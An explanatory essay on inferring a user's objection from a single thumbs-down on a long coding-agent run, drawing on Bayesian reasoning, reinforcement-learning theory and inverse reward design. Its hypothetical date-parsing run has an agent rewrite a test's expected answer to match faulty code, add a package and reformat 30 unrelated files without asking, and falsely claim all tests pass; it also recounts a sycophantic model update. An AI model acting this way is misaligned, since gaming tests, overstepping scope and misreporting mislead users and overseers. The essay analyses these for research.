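# Inferring what a user objected to from one negative rating of a long agent task

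## What has to be inferred from a single negative rating

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing documents, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Coding agents, which work inside a programmer's project, are a common kind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as working over many turns and changing their surroundings as they go, so one mistake can spread into later work. When an agent finishes, the user can often press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Anthropic notes that users rarely explain why something failed, so the developer has to infer from one click what the user disliked.

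An episode, or run, covers everything an agent does on one task, from the user's request to the agent's final message. Each action within it is a step: a tool call (running some other program), a file edit, a message. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of steps and observations, an observation being whatever the environment returned after a step, such as the contents of a file or an error. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, write one such unit of work as

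(u, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T)

where u is the user's request, a_t is the agent's step number t, o_t is the observation that follows it, and a_T is the step with which the agent declares itself finished. That declaration may be false. Anthropic gives the case of a flight-booking agent whose last message announces a booking, when only the booking database can settle whether a reservation exists.

A feature is any property of a step or of a whole run that a user might care about, such as editing tests, asking permission first or taking a long time. A rating is a single verdict on a whole episode. Products collect ratings in different ways. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has let users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at any point in the interaction. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a web platform for the same agent that asked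 for one to five stars each time the agent stopped work, and received ratings for only about 5% of interactions. The hardest case is a thumbs-down at the end with no comment, where the objection, meaning what the user actually disliked, has to be inferred.

### A date-parsing test and a thumbs-down

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a date-parsing test that has started to fail. The function being tested converts written dates into a standard form. The test is a short program that runs this function on a known input and compares the result with the expected answer.

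The agent takes 40 steps and 25 minutes. It opens the test and reads the parsing function, which is a sensible start. At step 12 it changes the expected answer in the test to match what the code returns, and leaves the code unchanged. At step 19 it adds a dependency on an outside package without asking. At step 27 it runs a formatting tool that changes the spacing and line breaks in 30 files unrelated to dates. At step 40 it writes that all tests pass, although it has not run them. The user presses thumbs-down and types nothing.

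| Label | Candidate objection | Place in the run | What the user would rather have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | The agent edited the test instead of the code | Step 12 | A repair to the parsing function |
| D | It added a dependency without asking | Step 19 | A question first, or a repair with no new package |
| R | It reformatted 30 unrelated files | Step 27 | Changes confined to the date code |
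| S | It was slow | The whole run | A result sooner |
| C | It said all tests pass without running them | Step 40 | A test run, or a plain statement that none took place |
| N | Nothing the agent did: a mis-click, an outage, a bad mood | Outside the agent's conduct | No change in the agent |

The user may have objected to a combination of rows. They might have accepted the 25 minutes for a real repair, or the new package if the agent had left the other 30 files alone. A real run of this length would also have many more than six candidates.

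What the user objected to depends largely on what they looked at before clicking. The elapsed time is hard to miss, and a list of changed files shows R. To find E, the user has to open the test and see that the expected answer is different. C is even harder to spot, because the final message reads exactly as it would if the tests had been run, and only the trajectory shows that they weren't. A user who discovers E two days later may have clicked thumbs-down because of R, or may even have clicked thumbs-up.

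### Whether, which step, which feature, how far

To learn from a single negative rating, a system has to infer whether the rating concerns the agent at all, which step prompted it, what the user disliked about that step, and which future situations the lesson applies to. It can get one of these right and still get the next one wrong.

Wang and colleagues warn that ratings may reflect surface impressions, accidental clicks or bugs that users discover late. If N is true, there is nothing to learn from the rating. But it isn't always clear whether a case belongs under N. Suppose a network fault took up 15 of the 25 minutes. The user's complaint is then S, and it is sincere, but the agent could have done nothing about most of that time. Wang and colleagues' list of 24 behavioural features for judging coding agents has two entries for infrastructure, one for outside faults, such as a platform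 limit, and one for faults caused by the agent's own earlier actions.

Attribution means assigning a rating or a failure to a particular step or feature. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods that work from scores, call the part that concerns steps credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to an outcome known only at the end. The timing of the rating doesn't identify the step, because the user clicks after step 40 whichever step annoyed them. Some objections also can't be traced to a single step. S is a sum over the whole run. C concerns both the message at step 40 and the absence of tests in the 39 steps before it, and the agent could have avoided it by running the tests or by admitting that it hadn't. Steps also affect one another. If the agent had run the date-parsing test before its final message, the test would have passed,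 because step 12 had already changed the expected answer to match the code. Fixing C alone would have made the agent's report true, but the repair would still have been worthless.

Identifying the step a user objected to doesn't establish what was wrong with it. Step 12 changed a test, covered up a fault in the code, and was done without telling the user. Each of these objections calls for different conduct next time. A user who objects only to not being told might accept the same edit with an explanation, particularly since "fix the failing test" can be read literally to mean that the test is at fault. At step 19, if the user objects to not being asked about the new package, the agent should ask next time, and the user may well agree. If the user wants no new packages at all, asking only wastes time. Labels such as "scope creep" (doing more than the user asked) and "risky actions without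 permission", both on Wang and colleagues' list, narrow the possibilities, but several can apply to the same step.

Suppose the system has reached E and has also correctly inferred that the user minded the agent changing an expected answer to suit faulty code. It still has to infer the scope of the lesson, the range of future situations to which it applies. "Never edit tests" is too broad. If the user decides next week that the function should return dates in a new format and asks the agent to update the tests, an agent following that rule would refuse or leave them out of date. This is over-generalization, applying a lesson where the user would not want it. "Never edit this test file" is too narrow, because an agent could leave the date-parsing test alone but still rewrite the expected answer of a failing time-zone test in the next file. This is under-generalization, failing to apply a lesson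 where the user would want it.

Let W be the situations where the user would want the lesson to apply, and L those where the agent applies it. Over-generalization means that L contains situations outside W, and under-generalization means that W contains situations outside L. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) defines scope similarly and distinguishes the situations that a written note covers from those where the agent acts on it.

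The rule "Never edit tests" makes both errors. It blocks legitimate maintenance, yet it lets the agent add a line to the parsing function that returns the right answer only for the date in the test. The user who held E would hardly be happier with that. A better rule would tell the agent to fix the code when the code is wrong and to tell the user before changing a test that looks wrong, but the rating contains none of these instructions.

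### What a system does with the rating

The inference matters because a person or program acts on it. A developer may train a model on the rating, an agent may save a rule based on it to memory, or a system may use it to choose a question to ask the user.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making it more likely to repeat what scored well. The score is called the reward, which RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* defines as a single number for the desirability of an action or state. A reward function is the rule that scores behaviour, and it represents what the user wants. One rule might start every run at 10 points and subtract 15 if the agent edits a test. Another might start at 10 and subtract half a point for each unrelated file the agent changes. Both give the 40-step run a score of −5, so both fit the thumbs-down. But if the agent rewrites a test again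 in a later run and leaves other files alone, that run scores −5 under the first rule and 10 under the second.

Developers can write a reward function by hand or fit one, called a reward model, to human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual recipe. Developers start with a language model that can follow requests, train a reward model on human preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Imitation learning instead trains the model to reproduce examples of good behaviour, without scores. Many developers use both, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal responses, written by people or existing models, before reinforcement learning. A bare thumbs-down doesn't include an example of the run the user would have liked. At most, a developer using imitation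 learning can leave the bad run out of the examples.

Developers do use ratings in training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user of its consumer products presses thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. OpenHands has let users share their feedback publicly for anyone to use in training. If a developer spreads the penalty for the date-parsing run evenly across all its steps, the agent becomes less likely to rewrite expected answers, but also less likely to open the failing test and read the function, which were the right things to do.

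Training on ratings from many users can also penalise the wrong feature of a response. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. It began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic, validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI's early assessment blamed a combination of changes, including the new signal, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. If that assessment is right, some users gave a thumbs-down because they disliked what the answer said, rather than because it was a bad answer.

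Longer tasks make it harder to infer what the user objected to. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described turning user responses in the coding tool Cursor into rewards for its model, Composer. They expected longer tasks to bring feedback that is rarer but "crisper", since the user would be judging a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Such feedback may show more clearly whether a run was acceptable, but it doesn't identify which of 40 steps made it unacceptable.

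A rule in memory changes the text the model reads, not the model itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, loads instructions that users write and also keeps its own notes, based on their corrections and preferences. Where a rule is stored helps determine its scope. A user can tie a rule to a file pattern, so that it loads only when the agent works with matching files; the agent's own notes belong to one project; rules in the user's personal folder apply to every project on the machine. If the lesson from E is stored under a pattern that matches only the date-parsing test, it doesn't protect the time-zone test. If "never edit tests" is stored in the personal folder, the agent also applies it in projects where half the work is updating tests. When a user types a correction, meaning feedback that states or shows what the agent should have done instead, the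 note can at least use the user's words. After a bare thumbs-down, whoever writes the note has to infer both what the user objected to and how widely the objection applies. An accidental click also does more harm here than in training, because the whole rule may be based on it, while in training it is one of a great many ratings.

Asking the user is the cautious option, but each question uses up some of their patience. "Did you mind that the agent changed the test?" settles only E. "What went wrong?" covers every row of the table, but the user has just chosen not to type and would have to type an answer. Asking a good question also requires a record of the run. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Claude Code's occasional survey, which asks how the session is going, keeps only the rating. A separate, optional request for the transcript may follow, and Anthropic cannot use either for training.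 A developer with only the rating could not even list E, D, R and C as candidates. If a system has the trajectory, it can ask only when the answer would change what the agent does. It need not find out whether the user meant D or R if, either way, the agent will from now on ask before changing anything beyond the date code. It is worth asking whether the user meant E or S, because a proper repair to the parsing function may well take longer than 25 minutes.

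## How much one rating can tell, in theory

We can use probability theory to calculate how far a single thumbs-down narrows down the six candidate objections to the date-parsing run. The calculation treats them as competing answers to the question of what this user minds most. Each candidate needs a prior, which is the probability that it is the right answer before the user has clicked anything. It also needs a probability that a user with that objection would press thumbs-down on this run. Even for E, that second probability is well below 1, because the edit is easy to miss and many users rarely rate.

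Bayes' rule combines these numbers:

P(candidate | thumbs-down) = P(candidate) × P(thumbs-down | candidate) / P(thumbs-down)

The bar means "given", and the denominator is the sum of the numerators over all six candidates. The resulting probabilities are the posterior. The priors and chances in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Candidate | Prior | Chance of a thumbs-down | Prior × chance | Posterior after a thumbs-down | Posterior after no thumbs-down |
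|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: edited the test | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| D: added a dependency | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| R: reformatted 30 files | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| S: was slow | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| C: claimed untested success | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| N: nothing the agent did | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The products add up to 0.4125, the overall chance of a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, E is the most likely at 36%, so a system that acts on its best guess is still wrong about 64% of the time. The click nearly rules out N, which drops from 15% to 2%. It helps much less in choosing between E and R, because users with either objection press the button about equally often. The odds of E over R rise only from 1.25:1 to 1.5:1.

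If the chance of a thumbs-down under E is 0.2 instead of 0.6, because few users notice the edited test, then the probabilities after a thumbs-down are 32% for R and 16% for E.

### The value of a rating and the value of a question

Uncertainty is usually measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, or in any yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The total uncertainty across several candidates, called entropy, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p), where p is each candidate's probability. Six equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2.58 bits. The invented priors have 2.53 bits, so they give little information about which candidate is correct.

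After a thumbs-down, the uncertainty falls by about a third of a bit, to 2.19 bits. Without a thumbs-down, it rises slightly, to 2.55 bits, because N becomes more likely and the probabilities of the other five become more nearly equal. Averaged over the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, the rating reduces the uncertainty by about 0.12 bits. Most of that, about 0.09 bits, concerns whether the user objected to anything in the agent's conduct at all, and just under 0.04 bits helps distinguish the five real objections from one another.

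Suppose that after the thumbs-down the system asks, "Was it the edited test?", and the user answers truthfully. The user says yes 36% of the time, which identifies the objection. Otherwise, five candidates remain, with 1.96 bits of uncertainty. On average the answer gives about 0.95 bits of information, nearly eight times as much as the rating. Asking "Was it something about the tests?" gives slightly more, 0.99 bits, because E and C together have 55% of the posterior probability, but a yes still leaves E twice as likely as C.

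A yes-or-no signal can carry at most one bit of information, however long the run behind it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this limit to reinforcement learning on language models, where an episode may run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) but teach the model only about one bit. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of roughly 10,000 maths problems, which provided at most 320,000 bits in all. A developer with that many scored episodes doesn't need to learn much from each, but an agent with one rating from one user does. A rating with more levels can carry more information. A one-to-five-star rating could carry up to 2.32 bits, and *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proposes graded scores for whole episodes because they express more than a binary verdict. But a two-star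 rating still doesn't show why the user withheld the other three.

### One constraint on many weights

The six candidates are a simplification, because users mind several things at once and to different degrees. A common way to model this gives each feature a weight and adds up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k

Here x₁ to x_k measure how much of each feature the run contained, and w₁ to w_k measure how much the user cares about each. The system gets the x's from the trajectory and has to infer the w's.

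The two scoring rules from the previous section are both of this kind: from a start of 10, either 15 points off for the edited test or half a point off per unrelated file. Plenty of mixtures also bring the run to −5, such as 9 points off for the test and a fifth of a point per file. With w_E for the test edit and w_R for each file, every pair of weights on the line

w_E + 30w_R = −15

fits equally well. That is the situation when the user reports an exact score of −5. A thumbs-down says only that the score was probably low, so the line widens into a blurred half of the plane. With k features instead of two, the rating is still just one noisy constraint, on k unknown weights.

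More ratings help only if the runs differ in a way that separates E from R. Suppose the agent's editor runs the formatter whenever the agent saves a test file, so that every run with E also has R, always with the same 30 files. Then only the sum w_E + 30w_R affects a score, and even a million ratings would determine that sum without showing how to divide it between the two terms.

A run that contains R without E shows how much each one lowered the score. Suppose the agent reformats 30 files again the following week but leaves the tests alone. If the user's exact score for that run is 10, the test edit accounts for the whole 15-point drop, whereas a score of −5 means the reformatting does.

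With thumbs ratings, the second run changes the odds but doesn't settle what the user objected to. This example starts from the posterior in the table, with a second run that is quick, honest and free of new packages. It assumes that the same user still has the same chief objection, with a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-down if that objection is R and 0.05 otherwise. A second thumbs-down raises the probability of R from 24% to 76%. Without one, R falls to 14% and E rises to 41%.

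The weighted sum can't represent an objection to one feature that depends on another. For a user who would accept the new package if the other files had stayed as they were, the weight of D depends on R. The model needs an extra feature for "D and R together" to represent this. Five features have ten such pairs, so including them all raises the number of weights from five to fifteen, but there is still only one rating to estimate them from.

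### What the theorems say about learning from verdicts

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analyze how fast a learner can improve when it sees every step it took but receives only one score per episode, the sum of the rewards. One of their reasons for studying this is that people may refuse to score every step, or may become impatient and more negative when asked for too much. They assume S possible situations, A possible actions and H steps per episode, and each action in each situation has a fixed average reward between 0 and 1. The learner counts how often each situation-action pair occurred in an episode. The score is approximately the sum of the unknown average rewards, each multiplied by its count, so each episode adds one noisy linear equation. The learner then estimates the rewards by least squares, choosing the values that minimize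 the total squared error.

They measure success by regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best possible behaviour over K episodes. If the learner already knows how its actions change the situation, one of their algorithms keeps regret below roughly S·A·H·√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound on that average.

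For a single episode, though, the guarantee is useless, because with K = 1 the bound is S·A·H, which is more than the maximum possible loss of H. The bound drops below the worst possible loss only when K exceeds (S·A)², which is about 10,000 episodes for 100 situation-action pairs. A coding agent would need far more, because its situation includes the whole state of the project and hardly ever repeats exactly.

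In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) study feedback that is closer to a thumbs-down. The learner gets one binary verdict at the end of each episode. They assume that the chance of a good verdict is given by the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of d features of the trajectory. For example, z = 0 gives 50% and z = −2 gives 12%. The learner knows the features but not the weights, and both have a bounded size. Under these assumptions, regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so it is possible to learn from verdicts alone.

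But one term of their bound multiplies that square root by √(κd)·d³, where κ measures how flat the logistic curve can get and is never below 4. With five features, that factor is at least about 559. Even without the bound's other terms and constants, the guarantee is meaningless until after 300,000 episodes. This upper bound is probably loose, so a real learner may do much better, but the bound doesn't help with the first episode.

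The curve is nearly flat at very low scores, so removing one fault barely changes the chance of a good rating. A run that scores −10 has about a 0.005% chance of a good rating. Removing a fault worth 4 points raises that chance only to 0.25%, so the user would almost certainly still press thumbs-down. If the date-parsing run contained several faults, each bad enough by itself to earn a thumbs-down, the rating would have been the same without any one of them.

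Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, show how much this costs by dividing each episode into m equal segments and giving the learner a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the analysis from small tables of situations to weighted features. In their hardest cases no algorithm can avoid regret that grows with

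√m · e^(H·r/2m)

where r is the largest reward or penalty a single step can carry. For 40 steps and r = 0.5, one verdict on the whole run gives a factor of about 22,000. Four verdicts, each on ten steps, bring it down to about 24. When the learner receives the numerical sum for each segment instead of a thumb, Liu and colleagues find that the number of segments hardly matters. So the trouble comes less from adding up the steps than from squeezing the total into a yes or no.

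Other work from 2025 and 2026 examines when learning from whole-run feedback takes only modestly more data and when it takes prohibitively more. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues that scores for whole runs have no inherent statistical disadvantage if the data cover the relevant situations well. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much data a learner needs when it works from a fixed log of past runs. To come within ε of the best behaviour, it needs on the order of H⁴/ε² runs, where H is the number of steps in a run. The known minimum with a reward for every step is on the order of H³/ε². They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of H even with good coverage, so the 2025 paper's claim can hold only if "no disadvantage" allows for factors of this sort. For 40-step runs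 that factor is 40, which a large company might accept.

Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of 2^H runs for a task of H steps if a single bad step makes the whole rating negative, as with a user who gives a thumbs-down whenever anything is unacceptable. In their construction, almost every run in the log fails, and the failures look much alike. At 40 steps, their inequality requires more than 270 billion runs before the learner is reliably any good. This is a worst case; an agent that usually does well and occasionally slips produces far more useful contrasts.

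Learning from final scores alone can be hard even when episodes are short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem with d features where a learner with only final scores needs a number of episodes exponential in d, although step-by-step rewards would make the problem easy. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) shows that if the learner sees the score but not the steps, as when a product stores ratings without trajectories, regret exponential in the length of the episode is unavoidable in general.

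All these results concern a learner that collects many scores produced by one fixed rule. A developer who pools thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from thousands of users has plenty of episodes, but each user applies their own rule. Ratings from a single user come closer to following a fixed rule, but that user's agent has very few episodes to learn from.

### What stays hidden after unlimited ratings

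*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats each kind of feedback as a function from the true reward function to data. If two reward functions give exactly the same data, even an infinite amount of that feedback can't distinguish them. Later work, such as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), uses the term "feasible set" for the reward functions that remain equally plausible.

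Skalse and colleagues calculate what is left for a learner that knows the exact score of every possible episode, which is vastly more than any thumbs-down provides. Two kinds of ambiguity survive. One is called potential shaping. It moves reward from one step to another by giving each situation s a number Φ(s) and adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is a discount on later rewards. Over a whole episode the additions cancel, provided Φ is zero at the start and the end.

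If we ignore the discount, one reward function might take off 10 points when the agent edits the test. Another might take off 10 only when the agent declares itself finished, if it has edited the test at any point. Setting Φ to 10 from the edit until the agent finishes, and to 0 elsewhere, turns the first function into the second. Every possible run gets the same total under both, so whole-run scores can never show whether the penalty belongs to the edit at step 12 or the declaration at step 40.

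It can be impossible to attribute the rating to a step, but this is often unnecessary if the aim is to improve the agent's behaviour and not to show the user an explanation. Potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best, so an agent trained on either reward function would learn to leave the test alone.

The other, more serious ambiguity is that ratings leave the reward completely open for situations that can't come up in the environment where they were collected. If the code is always at fault when a test fails in some project, we can't learn from that project's ratings what the user thinks about correcting a test that is itself wrong. Skalse and colleagues point out that when an agent can reach very different situations in a new environment, what it does there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases. So the scope of an objection can stay undetermined even after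 the ratings have settled everything about the cases they cover.

Inconsistent users can reveal more than consistent ones. If someone presses thumbs-down more often the more they mind, the frequencies over very many runs show how strong each objection is, whereas a user with a rigid threshold reveals only which runs fall below it. Skalse and colleagues prove a result of this kind for people comparing pairs of runs, but it requires people's mistakes to follow an exact formula, and they doubt that real people fit such formulas perfectly. They also show that combining two kinds of feedback reduces the ambiguity whenever neither kind already contains all the information in the other. This is another reason to ask a question after a rating instead of waiting for more ratings.

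### After one rating, mostly the prior

If only the priors of E and R in the table change, to 0.10 and 0.35, the same thumbs-down on the same run gives R 44% and E 15%. These priors might describe a user who has complained about sprawling changes before. In both versions, the thumbs-down multiplies the odds of E over R by 1.2, and the rest of the result comes from the priors.

A few bits of feedback can improve a model a lot if it already behaves nearly as wanted. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, uses this idea to explain why language models improve so quickly from one success-or-failure signal per long episode. It argues that earlier training on enormous amounts of text has already brought the model close to the wanted behaviour, so only a small correction remains. Game-playing systems that learned from scratch needed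 millions of hours of play. But the essay assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants, and a thumbs-down is a much less exact measure.

Inferring the objection from one thumbs-down therefore requires a prior about this user and this task that is already nearly right, and the rating can't supply it. That prior can come from base rates of what people object to in real use, from the request itself, and from what the user could see when they gave the rating.

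## Inverse reward design and reading feedback in its context

A user who presses thumbs-down on the date-parsing run is reacting to one run in one project, and usually has some better result in mind. Robotics researchers have worked out how to use this kind of context to interpret a different kind of evidence, the reward function that a designer writes by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, instead of simply maximizing it. Inverse reward design means inferring the intended reward from the written one.

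### A written reward as evidence

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that makes the robot behave well on maps of dirt and grass. This is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward she has in mind but can't fully write down. Later the robot comes to a patch of lava. Alice never thought of lava, so she gave it no penalty, and a robot that maximizes the proxy reward drives into it.

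But a penalty for lava would have made no difference on maps without lava, so its absence from the proxy isn't evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this into a model of the designer. She is more likely to write a proxy if it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment where she tested it:

P(proxy | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

M is the training environment, and ξ is a trajectory the robot follows there when it acts on the proxy. φ(ξ) lists the amount of each feature in that trajectory, and w\* is the list of true weights, so w\* · φ(ξ) is the same kind of weighted sum as in the previous section. E is the average over the trajectories the robot might follow. β measures how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best one. The sign ∝ means "proportional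 to".

Bayes' rule turns this around, giving the probability of each candidate set of weights w once Alice has written her proxy:

P(w | proxy, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̄) / Z(w)

φ̄ is the average feature content of the behaviour that her proxy produces in training. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. Dividing by it stops a candidate from gaining probability just because it gives high scores to everything.

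Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training map has two routes to the target. The dirt route crosses 8 squares of dirt, and the grass route crosses 3 squares of dirt and 3 of grass. Each square loses 1 point. Alice could write a proxy that picks either route, and she writes the one that picks the dirt route. If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt route is worth −8 and the grass route −6, and with β = 0.5 she had a 27% chance of writing that proxy. If each grass square takes away 2 extra points for her, the grass route is worth −12 and the chance is 88%. If we start with even odds that she minds grass, her choice raises the probability to 77%.

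Neither route crosses lava, so the chances are still 27% and 88% whatever weight Alice gives to lava. The posterior for the lava weight is therefore the same as the prior.

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still drive through it. Suppose a new map has a straight route of 6 squares, 2 of them lava, and a detour of 10 dirt squares. Each square takes off 1 point, and the robot thinks lava is equally likely to add −10, 0 or +10 points per square. The straight route is then worth −26, −6 or 14, which averages −6, while the detour is worth −10, so a robot that maximizes average reward takes the straight route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning, where the robot takes the route with the best worst case. The worst cases are −26 for the straight route and −10 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

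### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot that optimized the proxy reward as written with robots that used inverse reward design and risk-averse planning, and measured how often each entered lava.

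In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that inferred the reward treated either sensor as possibly the one Alice meant, so it headed for a target that both sensors recognized. The same ambiguity arose in the previous section, where every test edit came with reformatted files.

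Two harder versions replaced the terrain features with 50 numbers per square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fitted a reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples, and in the other, the designer trained a terrain classifier and rewarded its outputs.

The robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot, even when they had no feature for lava. Every method did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The paper plots these rates but doesn't give the numbers. No human designers took part, so the experiments test the inference and the planning but not the assumption about how designers make mistakes.

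### Extending the idea to a request and a thumbs-down

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't apply their method to ratings. It extends most easily to the user's request, since people also write requests with familiar circumstances in mind. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) draws this parallel, with the prompt as the proxy and the user's unstated intent as the true reward. Someone who types "fix the failing test" may picture a repair to the parsing function. They would then have no more reason to forbid changes to the expected answer than a designer would have to penalize lava on a map without lava, so leaving out the prohibition doesn't mean they would allow those changes.

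*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides a more general model that applies to the rating itself. It treats feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, some of which the person may never have seen listed. Because a reward function scores runs rather than clicks, each option needs a "grounding", the run it stands for. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × the reward of its run). This table lists four of the kinds of feedback the paper covers.

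| Feedback | The person's options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Run A or run B | The chosen run |
| Improvement | The robot's run or a better one supplied by the person | The chosen run |
| Off switch | Switch off or do nothing | The run up to that moment followed by standing still, or the complete run |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | For +1, the robot's run; for −1, the run the person expected |

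Jeon and colleagues ground punishment in the expected run because earlier studies found that people judge a robot relative to their expectations. Applied to a thumbs-down, this gives

P(thumbs-down) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(expected run) − r(actual run)]))

where r is the user's true reward. This is the logistic curve from the previous section, applied to the difference between two runs. If r is a weighted sum, any feature that is the same in both runs cancels out. A user who expected the job to take 25 minutes reveals nothing about S, the objection to slowness, by pressing thumbs-down.

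The expected run can also change what the system learns about the other candidates. Two scoring rules both gave the date-parsing run −5, one for the edited test and the other for the unrelated files. If the user expected a clean repair, the expected run scores 10 under both rules. With β = 0.2, each rule gives a 95% chance of a thumbs-down, so the click doesn't help to choose between them. But if the project's formatter always touches those files and the user expected it to, the expected run scores 10 under the test rule and −5 under the file rule. The chance of a thumbs-down is then 95% under the test rule and 50% under the file rule, so the click favours the test rule by nearly 2 to 1.

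The 50% also illustrates the problem with having only two options, since most users who get exactly what they expected press nothing. A model of product ratings therefore needs silence as a third option. Jeon and colleagues include doing nothing among the options for the off switch, but not for reward and punishment. If clicking takes some effort, users will mostly click when the run was much better or worse than they expected. A thumbs-down then suggests a fairly strong objection, while silence is weak evidence that the user was satisfied.

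The user could also have stopped the agent, typed a correction or restored the test by hand. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice", and tested in simulation whether it carries information. Their simulated person could either push a robot onto a different path or switch it off. When every possible push sent the robot through lava, switching it off was the better choice, and a learner that accounted for this became more confident that lava was bad. But when the simulated people chose the kind of feedback at random, the same reasoning misled the learner. A user who presses thumbs-down without typing anything may just be in a hurry, so a system shouldn't infer much from the missing comment.

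### Combining feedback and choosing what to ask

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) propose independent reward design in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Designers write a separate proxy reward for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. For each candidate true reward, the system calculates how likely a designer would be to write each proxy in its environment, then multiplies these probabilities together with the candidate's prior probability.

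Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people working on five grid maps and 60 people setting four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Across the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time than designing one reward for everything, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants saw the path they were meant to produce, so the studies don't show how well the method works when people must first decide what they want. In follow-up experiments, the method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, or with all five, it did about as well as designing a single reward.

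A system could combine several ratings from one user in the same way, interpreting each in light of its project and the run the user expected. The terrain result suggests, but doesn't show, that this would work best when each run contains only some of the candidate faults.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends inverse reward design by letting the system choose what to ask. Its example is an agent that buys flights for Alice, who prefers cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She writes a reward for price and layovers, and the agent correctly buys a $7 nonstop flight. But she forgot to include overnight flights in the reward, so on a later search the agent buys a cheap overnight flight. Ordinary inverse reward design couldn't have prevented this, because the reward she wrote showed only that the $7 flight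 was the best of the original options.

The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She would prefer the $7 flight to either, but choosing the $8 one shows that she'd pay more to avoid flying overnight. In simulations, small sets of options led to better behaviour in new environments than the ordinary method after as few as five questions, although larger sets taught the system more at first. Choosing questions for their expected information worked better than choosing them at random. For the date-parsing run, the system could similarly ask which is worse, a run that only edits the test or one that only reformats the 30 files.

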